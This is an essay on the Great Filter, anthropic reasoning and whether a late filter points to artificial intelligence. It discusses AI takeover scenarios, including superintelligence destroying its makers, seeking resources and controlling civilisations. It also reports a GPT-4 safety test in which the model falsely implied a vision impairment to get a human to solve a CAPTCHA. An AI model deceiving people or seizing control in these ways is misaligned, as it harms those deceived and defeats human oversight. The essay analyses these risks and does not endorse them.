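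This would mean that the origin of life could not explain the silence, even if life's origin were extraordinarily improbable. Turchin concludes that either the filter is ahead of us or aliens are hiding nearby. As with Hanson's idea that life drifted here from elsewhere, the later steps would have to account for about half of the filter's powers of ten. Since the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours a large s, most of that improbability would come from q.

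Turchin raises the obvious objection that life would also fill the galaxy if it started easily, without having to travel between stars. Both explanations would put life on many planets in a single galaxy, so SIA doesn't distinguish between them at that scale. Across many galaxies, SIA favours easy origins, because life that travels only between neighbouring stars would leave most galaxies empty. Turchin's argument is therefore strongest for someone who already has good chemical reasons to think that life almost never starts. For that person, microbes on Mars that were related to ours would fit well with SIA, and finding them would not be as harmless as it seemed when the only question was how easily life begins.

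### Too much confidence

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd, and Bostrom takes it as a reason to reject SIA.

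Grace's argument has the same structure. In one possible universe, r × s is 10^-22 and nearly every civilisation expands. In another, r × s is close to 1 and q is 10^-22. If the two start at even odds, SIA makes the second 10^22 times as likely as the first. If biologists then announced that complex cells almost never evolve, with only a one in a billion chance that they were wrong, the odds would still be ten trillion to one in favour of a late filter. The philosopher would conclude that the biologists had almost certainly made a mistake.

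Neal thinks the objection is weaker where theories disagree about how densely civilisations occur, because the silence limits the density and stops SIA from favouring ever larger numbers. This limit helps with the past steps. In his example, the average chance of a past step such as the evolution of many-celled life rises from 0.111 to 0.137 if civilisations never interfere with each other, but hardly changes if they often could. The limit doesn't help with q, because a tiny q allows many civilisations to arise without interfering. Where theories disagree about the size of the whole universe, Neal finds no clear answer.

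*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. If so, someone who rejects SIA to avoid Grace's conclusion that the filter is late would still have a different reason to expect humanity to end early.

Another reply is to accept SIA and apply it to simulated people as well. A civilisation that had spread across many galaxies might have enough computing power to simulate vast numbers of people who believed they lived on a planet like ours. If applying SIA means counting everyone in our apparent situation, these people should be counted too. Suppose a universe with a late filter has 10^22 civilisations at our stage, while one with an early filter has only one, which goes on to simulate 10^30 others. SIA then favours the early filter by a hundred million to one, but implies that we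 are almost certainly in a simulation. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that Carl Shulman and Bostrom largely dismiss Grace's conclusion for this reason.

This preserves q as a fact about real civilisations, though perhaps not about our own future. Simulating an early civilisation should take far less computing power than simulating one that fills a galaxy, so most simulations might stop before the people inside could expand. Anyone who is sure we are not simulated has to leave the simulated people out of the count, which brings the late filter back. The reply also depends on simulated people being conscious, or at least counting as observers. Under SIA, however, even a small chance that they do count would let them dominate the calculation.

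### If we don't know which rule is right

Someone who can't decide between these rules has to average over them. If you give even odds to SIA and to leaving our existence out, with the same log-uniform priors, your expected q after observing the silence is 0.0021. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that SIA is wrong.

How microbes on Mars would change this figure depends on whether they are evidence about the rules themselves. One view is that they aren't, because SIA is a principle of reasoning that we should accept or reject based on arguments such as the presumptuous philosopher, and nothing on Mars could make it more or less valid. Your odds on SIA would then stay even, and expected q would fall by 18 per cent, to 0.0017.

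The other view is that you should trust a rule more when its predictions succeed, which is how Olson and Ord treat the speed of spacecraft. The chance of life on Mars is about 50 per cent under SIA and 0.4 per cent if we leave our existence out. Finding life there would favour SIA by about 120 to 1, and your expected q would drop to about 0.00003, roughly a seventieth of what it was. Most of that drop would come from your greater trust in SIA, under which the outlook was already hopeless before the discovery.

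On this second view, an empty result would be much better news than it seemed before. A lifeless Mars would raise your expected q by a third, to 0.0028. If a perfect telescope then found no life on 50 habitable planets around other stars, SIA would be hard to believe with these priors. The chance of that result is about 98 per cent if we leave our existence out and 2 per cent under SIA. Someone who began the survey with even odds between the two rules would end it 98 per cent sure that SIA was the wrong one, and their expected q would have doubled.

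A defender of SIA could argue that the priors are wrong instead. If q can't be below 10^-7, the silence implies that r × s is about 10^-15 or less even under SIA, and r may well be small. The chance of life on Mars is then only about 3 per cent under SIA, so an empty survey would be weaker evidence against SIA. Finding life there would favour SIA by about 8 to 1.

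## Whether a late filter would point to artificial intelligence

A tiny q means that almost no civilisation like ours becomes visible, whatever the reason. Such civilisations might destroy themselves, or live contentedly around a single star for a billion years. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a popular explanation, because people could build a dangerous AI long before they settle anywhere beyond Earth. But an AI able to destroy its makers might also spread through space, in which case astronomers should have seen the results somewhere.

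### What might stop a civilisation from becoming visible

Bostrom lists dangers that could end a civilisation or permanently limit it. They include nuclear war fought with much larger arsenals than today's, an engineered pathogen, a physics experiment that goes wrong, and a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people in practically every kind of thinking) with destructive goals. A civilisation could also survive but stagnate, for instance under a worldwide totalitarian regime that used surveillance and mind control to prevent revolution. Wilman and colleagues add limits on energy or technology that could make spreading through the galaxy much harder than we suppose.

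To explain the silence, each candidate needs a strong assumption about practically every civilisation:

| Candidate | What would have to be true almost everywhere |
|---|---|
| War, a pathogen or another disaster | It kills everyone, including any settlers on other worlds |
| Destructive AI | It destroys its makers and never expands |
| Permanent stagnation | It lasts for billions of years |
| Infeasible travel | Neither people nor machines can reach other stars |
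| Staying home | No group ever leaves, and nobody's descendants change their minds |

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes falling birth rates as another candidate. He calculates that if women everywhere eventually have 1.35 children on average, fewer than 10,000 people will be left soon after the year 3000. He expects prosperous alien civilizations to decline in the same way. But if some families kept having many children, and their children did the same, they would make up a growing share of the population. Falling birth rates would therefore lead to extinction everywhere only if no such group lasted on any planet.

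### A danger that almost nobody survives

Each candidate has to pass Bostrom's test, which is that a late filter must stop practically every civilisation.

A danger that destroyed 999 of every thousand civilisations would account for only three of the filter's 22 powers of ten. If one civilisation like ours had arisen in each of the universe's 100 billion galaxies, 100 million would have survived to expand. The danger could explain the silence only if about a thousand civilisations or fewer had ever reached our stage, in which case most of the filter would be early.

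Estimates of the risk to humanity are usually much lower than that. Wilman and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance that humanity will be destroyed within the next century. If every civilisation faced those odds once, five in six would survive, and the danger would account for less than a tenth of one power of ten of the filter.

A small risk can add up if it never goes away. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives an example in which a million people or groups each have a one in a billion chance of ending civilisation in any year. The total risk is about one in a thousand per year. At that rate, half of all civilisations are gone after 700 years, and only one in 10^24 is left after about 56,000 years.

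That is enough for the whole filter, but a civilisation might become safe sooner. If it took 1,000 years to settle too many places for any single pathogen to reach, more than a third of civilisations would succeed at the same yearly risk. Stopping all but one in 10^22 in that time would take a risk of about 5 per cent every year. If even one civilisation in a million became safe, the danger could account for at most six of the filter's 22 powers of ten.

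Several dangers together could account for more of the filter than one alone. Eight independent dangers, each survived by one civilisation in a thousand, would account for 24 powers of ten. They are unlikely to be independent, though, because a civilisation careful enough to survive one would probably have a better chance of surviving the others.

The candidates that pass Bostrom's test most easily follow from physics, which is the same everywhere. A commenter on the blog post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI) suggests that the smallest self-sustaining economy might be too big to fit in a starship. Civilisations would then spread only as far as spare parts could reach, which would limit them all without harming them. The same commenter imagines a deadlier version, in which every curious civilisation eventually performs an experiment that unexpectedly wrecks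 its planet.

Bostrom is reluctant to call any technology permanently infeasible unless it conflicts with a hard physical limit. He also doubts that everyone would choose to stay home, since most of the resources are in space and a civilisation might change its mind after fifty thousand years. A regime that stopped a civilisation from expanding for only that long would not be enough to act as the filter either.

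### The case for AI

AI meets part of Bostrom's test well, because any civilisation that develops computers might eventually build it. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that AI also arrives at a particularly bad time. AI is mainly a problem of computation and can advance very quickly, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and the needs of living bodies. A civilisation would therefore develop superintelligence while everyone still lived on one planet.

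Garrett describes two ways AI could destroy a civilization. Rival powers might hand military decisions to AI, and a conflict could escalate into nuclear war before anyone had time to stop it. Or a superintelligence might find living beings a nuisance because of the energy and space they need, and release a deadly virus. A species with settlements on several planets might survive such a disaster on one of them and learn from it. Garrett expects superintelligence within decades, but thinks self-sufficient settlements could take centuries.

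From this, Garrett estimates that a civilisation sends out detectable radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. In an article for The Conversation, he suggests this period might be less than 100 years, counting from 1960, when interstellar communication first became possible, to the possible arrival of superintelligence in 2040. With optimistic values for the other terms in the Drake equation, the number of civilisations in our galaxy at any time is about a hundredth of their average lifetime in years, so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations.

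Such a low number would explain why radio searches have found nothing, but not why nobody has filled the galaxy. Garrett's values imply that a new civilisation appears about once a century, or 100 million over ten billion years. If one in a thousand avoided disaster, 100,000 civilisations could have expanded. If those survivors lasted a billion years each, the average lifetime across all civilisations would be about a million years. The estimate of 100 to 200 years therefore already assumes that almost nobody escapes.

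Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, arrives at AI by ruling out other candidates. He argues that an early filter would make Earth implausibly special. He considers natural disasters too rare, citing an estimate that they have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Climate change is slow enough for a civilisation to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, and countries that have them are afraid to use them. That leaves technologies that spread quickly and are hard to control, of which AI seems the best example.

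In dismissing an early filter, Bailey overlooks the selection effect that Bostrom described. Bailey's case against climate change and nuclear war as the filter is stronger, because at least some civilisations would probably deal with them in time.

But some civilisations might deal with AI in time too, perhaps by building it slowly or finding a reliable way to make it safe. Garrett thinks that rivalry between nations makes AI very difficult, if not impossible, to regulate. That may be true on Earth, but a species that cooperated better, or had only one government, would not be under the same pressure.

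### An expanding AI would be visible

Even if AI destroyed every civilisation that built it, that might not explain the silence. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* discusses Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." An AI that killed its makers and then took stars apart for energy would be as conspicuous as a peaceful civilisation that took stars apart. q therefore includes both cases.

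Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that even if the short lifetime applies to living civilisations, searches for technology should detect the machines that replaced them, and so far they have found none.

Two ideas that Bailey borrows from Bostrom strengthen the objection. One is that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. The other is that very different final goals would lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Bailey uses these ideas to explain why an AI might come into conflict with people. But most resources are in space, so the same reasoning suggests that the AI would expand into space.

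Katja Grace had argued by 2010 that evidence that much of the Great Filter lies ahead is evidence against humanity being about to create an AI that takes over the reachable part of the universe. If we were about to create such an AI, our planet would be about to get through the entire filter, so everything that stops other planets would already be behind us. Grace concludes that we are less likely to colonise space than we might have thought, whether peacefully or horribly.

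How much less likely an expanding AI becomes depends on the prior and on how we treat our own existence. If AI accounts for a fixed share of q, then with the independent log-uniform prior down to 10^-100, the silence lowers the chance of an expanding AI by only 2 per cent, and finding microbes on Mars would lower it by a further 18 per cent. Under SIA, the silence alone implies that any kind of expansion is practically impossible. Grace notes that the result under SSA depends on whether the reference class includes AIs. If it does, we should strongly doubt that an expanding AI is coming, and if it doesn't, we should strongly expect one.

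Someone convinced that the filter lies ahead should therefore worry less about an expanding AI, and someone convinced that such an AI is coming should think that the filter lies behind us. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) concludes from this that if we had convincing evidence for both dangers, we should possibly be more optimistic than if we had it for only one.

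A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a late filter, a 10 per cent chance of an expanding AI and an 80 per cent chance of neither. There is a 90 per cent chance that a panel of experts is reliable and warns of a danger if and only if it is real. Otherwise, the panel tosses a coin to decide on each warning. If it warns only of a late filter, the chance that one of the two dangers is real rises from 20 to 83 per cent. If it also warns of an expanding AI, it can't be reliable, because both dangers can't be real, and the chance falls back to 20 per cent.

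### Does the silence make AI safer?

The forum post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that the silence itself is good news about AI. If AI could take over Earth and keep growing, it reasons, the same should have happened in countless other places, and we would see stars behaving strangely. We don't, so the post concludes that something probably stops AI from growing that far.

Replies to the post point out that this assumes other civilisations existed to build AI. If the filter is early, nobody else may have reached our stage, and we would see no other civilisations however dangerous AI is. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives an extreme example in which only one planet in 10^100 produces intelligent life, but one civilisation in ten survives the arrival of superintelligence. We would then expect to see no other civilisations, and our chance of surviving AI would still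 be one in ten.

The visibility objection is also weaker if AIs expand at almost the speed of light, because any civilisation expanding that fast would reach us soon after we could first see it.

### AI scenarios that escape the objection

We can split q into two parts:

q = (chance that the makers survive AI × chance that they then expand) + (chance that AI destroys them × chance that the AI then expands).

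A civilisation could survive and expand through space, or an AI could destroy it and then expand. Both outcomes must be very unlikely to explain why we see no sign of expansion. If AI destroys practically every civilisation, the first is very unlikely, but the probability of the second is then about the chance that a destructive AI expands. If one such AI in a million did so, AI could account for at most a factor of a million in the Great Filter, however deadly it was.

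In two accounts, AI does not outlast the civilisation that built it. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett imagines rival military AIs destroying a whole civilisation, themselves included. In Dougan's version, machines remain tools and stop working after the last of their makers dies. Dougan also argues that machines will never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe, but this doesn't follow. There may have been no other civilisations to build such machines, and a self-copying probe wouldn't need to be conscious to spread.

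This scenario is more plausible with fairly limited AI than with superintelligence. A limited AI might start a catastrophe while still depending on people for electricity and repairs, whereas a more capable system could probably keep itself running. For limited AI to be the filter, almost every civilisation would have to destroy itself before building anything more capable.

**AI with no reason to expand.** A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagines an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might stimulate the pleasure centres of everyone's brain, blow up the Sun and shut itself down. Another commenter replies that an AI trying to make success as certain as possible might send out probes anyway, to make sure the Sun stayed destroyed. An AI with a modest goal can still have a reason to acquire more resources if they make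 failure slightly less likely.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* discusses a different reason, which Sergey Popov proposed in 2026. As civilisations grow more complex, they may leave major decisions to AI, and a rational AI might see no point in a galactic empire that people wanted mainly for prestige. The paper accepts this but doubts that every AI would refuse to send anything. A few probes could preserve knowledge and life in case of disaster at home, and sending them would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of solar collectors in nine hours. Even if most AIs declined, a few with different goals could seed a large region.

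A totalitarian regime might use AI to detect and suppress all opposition, or an AI might keep its makers alive but forbid them to leave their planet. Such control could last much longer than any human government, since an AI need not grow old or be replaced by a successor with other ideas. But to explain the Great Filter, it would have to last for billions of years on practically every planet where a civilization reached this stage.

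A single AI could also stop many civilisations, so each would not have to fail for its own reasons. Commenters suggest that an old civilisation may have left machines throughout the galaxy that let others reach our stage but no further. Bailey similarly describes an AI that has already destroyed its makers and moves through space, eliminating any rivals that reveal themselves. But the AI would have to spread across the galaxy without our noticing, and unless it could also stop civilisations in other galaxies, something else would have to explain why we see no sign of them there.

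*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that AI would spread widely but too thinly to be detected. It would avoid visible activity because that wastes resources, and would either ignore living civilisations or study them. Small probes might well go unnoticed, but an AI that used most of a star's light would have to give off nearly all that energy as heat, which could make it detectable. If every AI were hard to detect, we could learn very little from the silence about what happened to their makers.

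*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* also predicts quiet expansion, but draws a different conclusion. It argues that old machines should have left at least a few small artefacts in or near our solar system. Since nobody has found any, it concludes that probably no civilisation within reach of us ever built a self-sustaining industry in space. It places a likely filter just before that stage, with AI as one of several possible causes. But the search for artefacts has been limited, so their apparent absence is weak evidence.

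### What a late filter would do to the chance of an AI disaster

This example uses made-up probabilities to show how the visibility objection works. Suppose someone gives the five futures in the table the probabilities in the middle column, then learns for certain that humanity will never become visible. "Stay home" covers staying by choice, because of stagnation, or because travel is infeasible.

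| Future | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI destroys us and expands | 30% | 0% |
| AI destroys us and doesn't expand | 10% | 33% |
| Another disaster destroys us | 10% | 33% |
| We survive but stay home | 10% | 33% |
| We expand through space | 40% | 0% |

The news rules out both futures in which something from Earth expands. The other three were equally likely, so each now has a probability of one third. The total chance of an AI disaster falls from 40 to 33 per cent, but the chance of a non-expanding AI disaster rises from 10 to 33 per cent. The chance of a disaster of any kind rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The news is therefore bad overall, even though it makes an AI disaster less likely.

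The result depends on how the original 40 per cent is divided between AI that expands and AI that doesn't. If AI that doesn't expand accounted for 2 of the 40 percentage points, the total chance of an AI disaster would fall to 9 per cent. If it accounted for 30, the chance would rise to 60 per cent, and at about 13 it would stay the same. Whether a late filter would point to AI therefore depends on whether a destructive AI would be likely to spread, and finding a fossil wouldn't help us determine that.

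A real discovery would also have a much smaller effect than certain knowledge. Suppose finding Martian microbes lowered the chance that we become visible by 18 per cent, as it did under the log-uniform prior, from 70 to 57 per cent. The total chance of an AI disaster would then fall from 40 to 39 per cent. If the discovery instead halved the chance that we become visible, the total chance of disaster would fall to 37 per cent.

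The table also leaves out what the news implies about other civilisations. A late filter would mean that practically every civilisation fails to become visible, which favours causes that work everywhere. Suppose that if a non-expanding AI stops us, there is a one in ten chance that the same thing stops practically everyone. Suppose the chance is one in a hundred for other disasters and one in two for staying home, which is higher because travel between the stars might be physically infeasible. Multiplying each cause's original 10 points by its chance gives 1 for a non-expanding AI disaster, 0.1 for other disasters and 5 for staying home. Their probabilities are then 16, 2 and 82 per cent.

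Swapping the chances assigned to AI and to civilisations staying home would reverse the first two of those results. The universality test doesn't necessarily make AI a more likely explanation for a late filter, and it could just as easily favour one in which nobody is harmed.

### Evidence from AI itself

Researchers can also study how dangerous AI is by testing it directly. Bailey describes a safety test of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The model got a human worker to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots, after falsely implying that it had a vision impairment. Researchers can repeat and vary such tests on newer systems, whereas the lack of detected alien civilizations is a single observation with many possible explanations.

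Some evidence from 2026 bears on whether an AI would have the means to expand. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, SpaceX unveiled a satellite in June for running AI in orbit and planned to seek permission for up to a million of them. The paper describes this as a commercial ambition, not a proven technology, and gives a rough guess of 50 to 200 years before industry in space can sustain itself. If such projects succeed, AI and space technology may develop together, whereas Garrett expects one to come long before the other.

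Direct study has not produced a precise estimate either. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller cautiously puts humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence at between 10 and 40 per cent, partly because even an AI with the wrong goals might find it useful to keep people alive and leave them a small share of the universe's resources. In the example above, finding Martian microbes changed the estimated chance of an AI disaster by one to three percentage points, far less than the 30-point width of Miller's range.

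## Whether a late filter is bad news and what to do about it

Suppose scientists confirm that life on Mars began independently of life on Earth, and expected q falls. Hanson and Bostrom call this bad news because our chances look worse. People also call news bad when it reveals a worse world than they had hoped for, or when it forces them to change their plans. But a universe with a late filter may contain more good than one with an early filter, and we can't tell from a low estimate of our chances whether it is worth trying to improve them.

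### Would you choose an early filter?

In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, Wei Dai (2010) replied to Hanson and Bostrom with two thought experiments involving Omega, an imaginary being that can predict people's decisions.

In the first, Omega will toss a fair coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. The toss takes place either one minute from now or in five years. You choose which, but only on the day before the five years are up, so Omega acts on its prediction of your choice. Today you would want your later self to choose the late toss, because it guarantees everyone five more years. On the day you choose, you might be tempted by the early toss. You would still be alive, so an early toss must have come up tails, while a late one would give you an even chance of dying the next day. Dai thinks you should still choose the late toss.

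The second experiment moves the early danger into the distant past. A million years ago, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press a certain button today, and tossed a coin. On tails, it did nothing. On heads, it destroyed Earth immediately if it had predicted that you wouldn't press the button, and otherwise set the device to destroy Earth right after you press it.

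Refusing to press feels safe, since Earth is plainly still here. But compare the two policies from the beginning:

- If you are someone who presses, Earth is certain to have its last million years, and then has an even chance of a future.
- If you are someone who refuses, Earth has an even chance of having both the last million years and a future, and an even chance of having neither.

The future is equally likely either way, so pressing is better as long as the last million years were worth having. Dai concludes that we would choose a late filter over an early one if we could, and that it makes no sense to be disappointed to learn that we have one.

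### Better for the universe, worse for us

Dai's claim about the universe as a whole is hard to fault. Suppose two universes each produce one visible civilisation. In the first, a single planet reaches our stage, and its civilisation expands. In the second, a trillion planets reach our stage and only one civilisation expands. The second universe has as much expansion as the first, plus the histories of nearly a trillion other civilisations, so it is better if those histories are good on the whole. But a civilisation at our stage is certain to expand in the first universe and has a one in a trillion chance in the second.

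In Verendel and Häggström's model, too, finding life makes the universe look more fertile at every stage, even though any one civilisation like ours looks less likely to succeed. In a new calculation using the independent log-uniform prior down to 10^-100, the find that lowers expected q by 18 per cent also multiplies the expected number of civilisations like ours by more than a hundred. Even the expected number of visible civilisations in another region as large as the observable universe rises about ninefold, from roughly 0.0001 to 0.001.

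In the comments under Dai's post, Hanson agreed that it is "good from a God-view if filters are late", but said the news is still discouraging for people who already know that they exist and have passed every earlier step. When Dai suggested that we might feel less discouraged if we took the wider view, Hanson replied that he mostly wants information that will help him make choices for himself and his descendants. Any preference he might have had for late filters before the universe began has little bearing on those choices.

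Another commenter used the coin to argue that, other things being equal, we should prefer a late toss to an early one, but that we should prefer an early toss we know came up tails to a late toss that could still come up heads. We can therefore prefer a late toss and still be glad to have survived an early one. Similarly, seeing a doctor about a strange headache is a good decision, but learning that you have a brain tumour is still bad news.

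A third commenter imagined a disease that nearly everyone has and that is thought to kill by age 20. You are 25 and believe you have escaped it. Then a scientist discovers that the disease can take until age 30 to kill. The discovery is bad news for you, even though it is good news for people in general, many of whom will live longer than expected.

Dai later admitted that he didn't really know why people divide news into good and bad, and that he "may very well be wrong" about the late filter. He still thought that ordinary decision theory has serious flaws and that we should try to take the wider perspective.

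His objection succeeds against the idea that a find would reveal a worse universe, but it doesn't affect the claim that a find would lower our estimate of our own prospects, because that estimate already takes our existence into account. Nobody at our stage can choose where the filter lies. How sad we should be depends on how much we care about our descendants compared with everyone else's, which no probability calculation can settle.

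Dai's preference for later dangers does apply to the dangers still ahead of us. Even if we can't avoid a disaster, postponing it can be better, because everyone who lives in the meantime gains.

### More caution and more refuges

Hanson wrote in 1998 that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be "bad (though valuable) news". It would be valuable because people who know they face a large late filter may be able to improve their chances. He suggested looking harder for plausible disasters, such as nuclear war or ecological collapse, and protecting ecosystems even if this substantially slowed economic growth. He also wanted particular caution about physics experiments that might destroy the world.

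Hanson gave a much higher priority to projects like Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona where people tried to live on the air and food produced inside. Such a refuge might let a few people survive a disaster that killed everyone else. To find out whether these sacrifices are necessary, he recommended studying the whole path from dead matter to visible civilisations much more carefully.

In a later post, *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson says he has changed his mind about which future filter is most likely. He notes that Earth may support life for another 1.5 billion years. A disaster that killed every human, or even most multicellular life, would therefore be a delay rather than a filter, because evolution would have time to produce something like us again.

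This depends on intelligence being fairly easy to evolve from the life that remained. Hanson thinks it probably is, because the trend towards bigger brains looks steady over the last half-billion years. Anyone who suspects that language or human intelligence was one of the hard steps should expect human extinction to be final.

Hanson then divides the possible late filters into disasters of too little coordination, which a world government might have prevented, and disasters of too much. In the second kind, a world government stops anyone from leaving for as long as life survives, perhaps because it fears that distant colonists would outgrow it. He finds neither kind likely but worries about both to a similar degree, so he doesn't know whether more or less world government would be safer.

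Refuges could help against a war or a pathogen, but not against a government powerful enough to close them. If Hanson is right, a discovery on Mars would strengthen the case for caution without showing which institutions to build. Wilman and colleagues say that finding planets with life but no sign of technology would leave us without an example of a technological society that has lasted, though it wouldn't mean that humanity will soon die out.

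### Why keep looking?

Bostrom argues that hoping Mars is lifeless is no reason to avoid looking for life there. He writes that if Mars ever had life, "we might as well find out about it", because we would learn something about the dangers ahead and about what humanity might become.

The search doesn't change where the filter is, and, as with the search for life on Mars, we can't expect it to make us more pessimistic on average. But it can help us make better decisions. If a costly set of refuges is worth building only when a large danger lies ahead, evidence of that danger could lead us to build them and save lives, while evidence against it could save us the money.

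Researchers usually justify listening for alien radio signals by what aliens might teach us. Hanson thinks the prospect of finding nothing should encourage the search too, because hearing nothing from civilizations at our level of technology would be good news.

Bostrom suggests that the greatest benefit of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence could be a less direct one. Expensive telescopes and complicated data make a subject scientifically respectable, and academics may then be willing to think about questions they would otherwise leave to cranks. A commenter on Dai's post adds that fossils on Mars would give people another reason to go there.

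### If everyone else has failed

In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Carl Shulman raises a problem for any plan to escape a late filter. He begins with a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in their work on decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death waiting there, because Death had predicted that he would flee to Aleppo.

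If almost every civilisation like ours fails to expand, then almost none adopts a strategy that works. So our adopting a particular strategy is evidence that it won't work. Shulman says that to expect success, we would need to think the strategy very good on its merits and also be very confident that hardly anyone else had tried anything as good. Knowing about the Great Filter can't be enough, since many other civilisations would have known about it too. A commenter on Dai's post had made the same objection to Hanson's refuges, arguing that if they worked, some civilisation would have used them and colonised the universe.

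The strength of this argument depends on how many civilisations have built refuges. Suppose a trillion had reached our stage long ago and one in a hundred had built them. Ten billion civilisations with refuges would then have failed to become visible, and we could be 95 per cent confident that a civilisation with refuges has less than about a 1 in 3 billion chance of expanding. If only 50 civilisations had reached our stage and none had built refuges, we could learn nothing about refuges from the silence.

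The strength of Shulman's argument also depends on what counts as failure. A civilisation might use refuges to survive a pandemic, then live quietly around its own star for a billion years. Astronomers would see the same empty sky as if everyone had died. The argument is therefore much stronger against plans for filling the galaxy than against plans for staying alive.

It also isn't an argument for doing nothing. Staying in Damascus would not have saved the man if Death had predicted he would stay, and civilisations that took no precautions haven't spread visibly through space either. To choose between two strategies, we need to know which is more likely to work, and we can't learn that from the fact that both usually fail.

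Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose that if every sensible plan leads to the same trap, humanity could try to escape it by choosing at random which technologies to develop and which to abandon. They consider a case in which about 100 civilisations have already failed. Seven random yes-or-no choices give 128 possible paths, so if only one path is safe, the chance of finding it is a little under 1 per cent.

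They acknowledge that if every civilisation chose at random, most would miss the best strategy, and the gambling could itself be the filter. They therefore suggest first tossing a coin to decide whether to gamble at all. They also accept that choosing at random makes sense only for someone sure that the silence has no other explanation. Nobody is sure of that, and if the filter is early or the dangers ahead are ordinary, choosing at random could mean abandoning precautions that would have worked.

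In a 2017 paper quoted by Turchin and Yampolskiy, Miller and Felton suggest a less reckless way to be unusual, which is to give extra attention to knowledge that earlier civilisations could not have had. For example, if nobody could detect dark energy until the universe reached roughly its present age, nobody a billion years ago could have tried a strategy that relied on it. They also recommend favouring obvious strategies that take few resources less than we otherwise would, since others have probably tried them.

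Another suggestion, from Paul Almond, is to adopt a firm policy of never becoming visible. If other civilisations reason as we do, our choosing this policy would be evidence that they chose it too, and the silence would no longer imply that they had died. But our decision can't change what happened to them. Someone who thinks a choice should be judged by its effects has no reason to hide, and hiding would give up the future Hanson hoped for.

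### A smaller chance can still be worth improving

The value of a precaution depends on how much it raises our chances of survival, and that increase can be large or small whatever our chances were to begin with. The following example uses made-up figures for one safety programme in three possible situations.

| Situation | Chance of success without the programme | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
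| The worst is behind us | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| A grave but beatable danger lies ahead | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Almost nobody gets through | about 0% | about 0% | about 0 |

Suppose you give these situations probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The chance of success is then 65 per cent without the programme, and the programme would add 1.7 percentage points. Then someone finds life on Mars, and your probabilities change to 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The chance of success without the programme drops to 47.5 per cent, but the programme would now add 1.75 points. The find makes success much less likely but barely changes how much the programme would help.

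The value of trying could rise or fall with different figures. If the discovery mainly made you believe in the beatable danger, you should spend more on the programme. If it convinced you that almost nobody gets through, you should spend less, though you might still pay for measures that would give people a few more centuries.

How long the danger lasts also matters. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad challenges the common belief that reducing threats to humanity's survival is astronomically important. His challenge holds even for people who think the threats are severe. If the chance of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century raises that to five. If the chance is 1 per cent in every century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century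 in both cases because the later danger remains.

Suppose the danger comes only once, so that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk this century and would then be safe for a million years. Removing the risk would gain 2,000 centuries on average. A late filter is therefore a better reason to spend on safety if it is a single obstacle that we can get past than if it is a permanent hazard.

Dai denies that a late filter is bad news, but he gives another reason to spend money on guarding against one. He uses updateless decision theory, under which you choose whatever would turn out best across all the universes that contain someone in exactly your position. The money is wasted in universes where the filter is entirely early. But universes with a late filter contain more civilisations like ours, so more of the people facing our decision live where the money can help.

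Suppose an early-filter universe has one such civilisation, a late-filter universe has a thousand, and you think the two kinds of universe are equally likely. A programme costs each civilisation one unit of wealth and saves it two units if the filter is late. If you considered only one civilisation in each universe, the gain and the loss would cancel out. If you count them all, the programme gains a thousand units in the late-filter universe and loses one in the early-filter universe. Counting them all therefore favours precautions, much as the self-indication assumption does, but doesn't require you to believe that a late filter is more probable.

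One commenter objected that our copies in early-filter universes can each affect a larger share of their universe's resources. If the goal is to fill the universe, this can cancel Dai's advantage completely. A thousand civilisations that each have a one in a thousand chance of expanding will on average produce as much expansion as one that is certain to expand. Having more civilisations therefore matters most when a precaution brings benefits before any of them expands, as preventing a nuclear war would.
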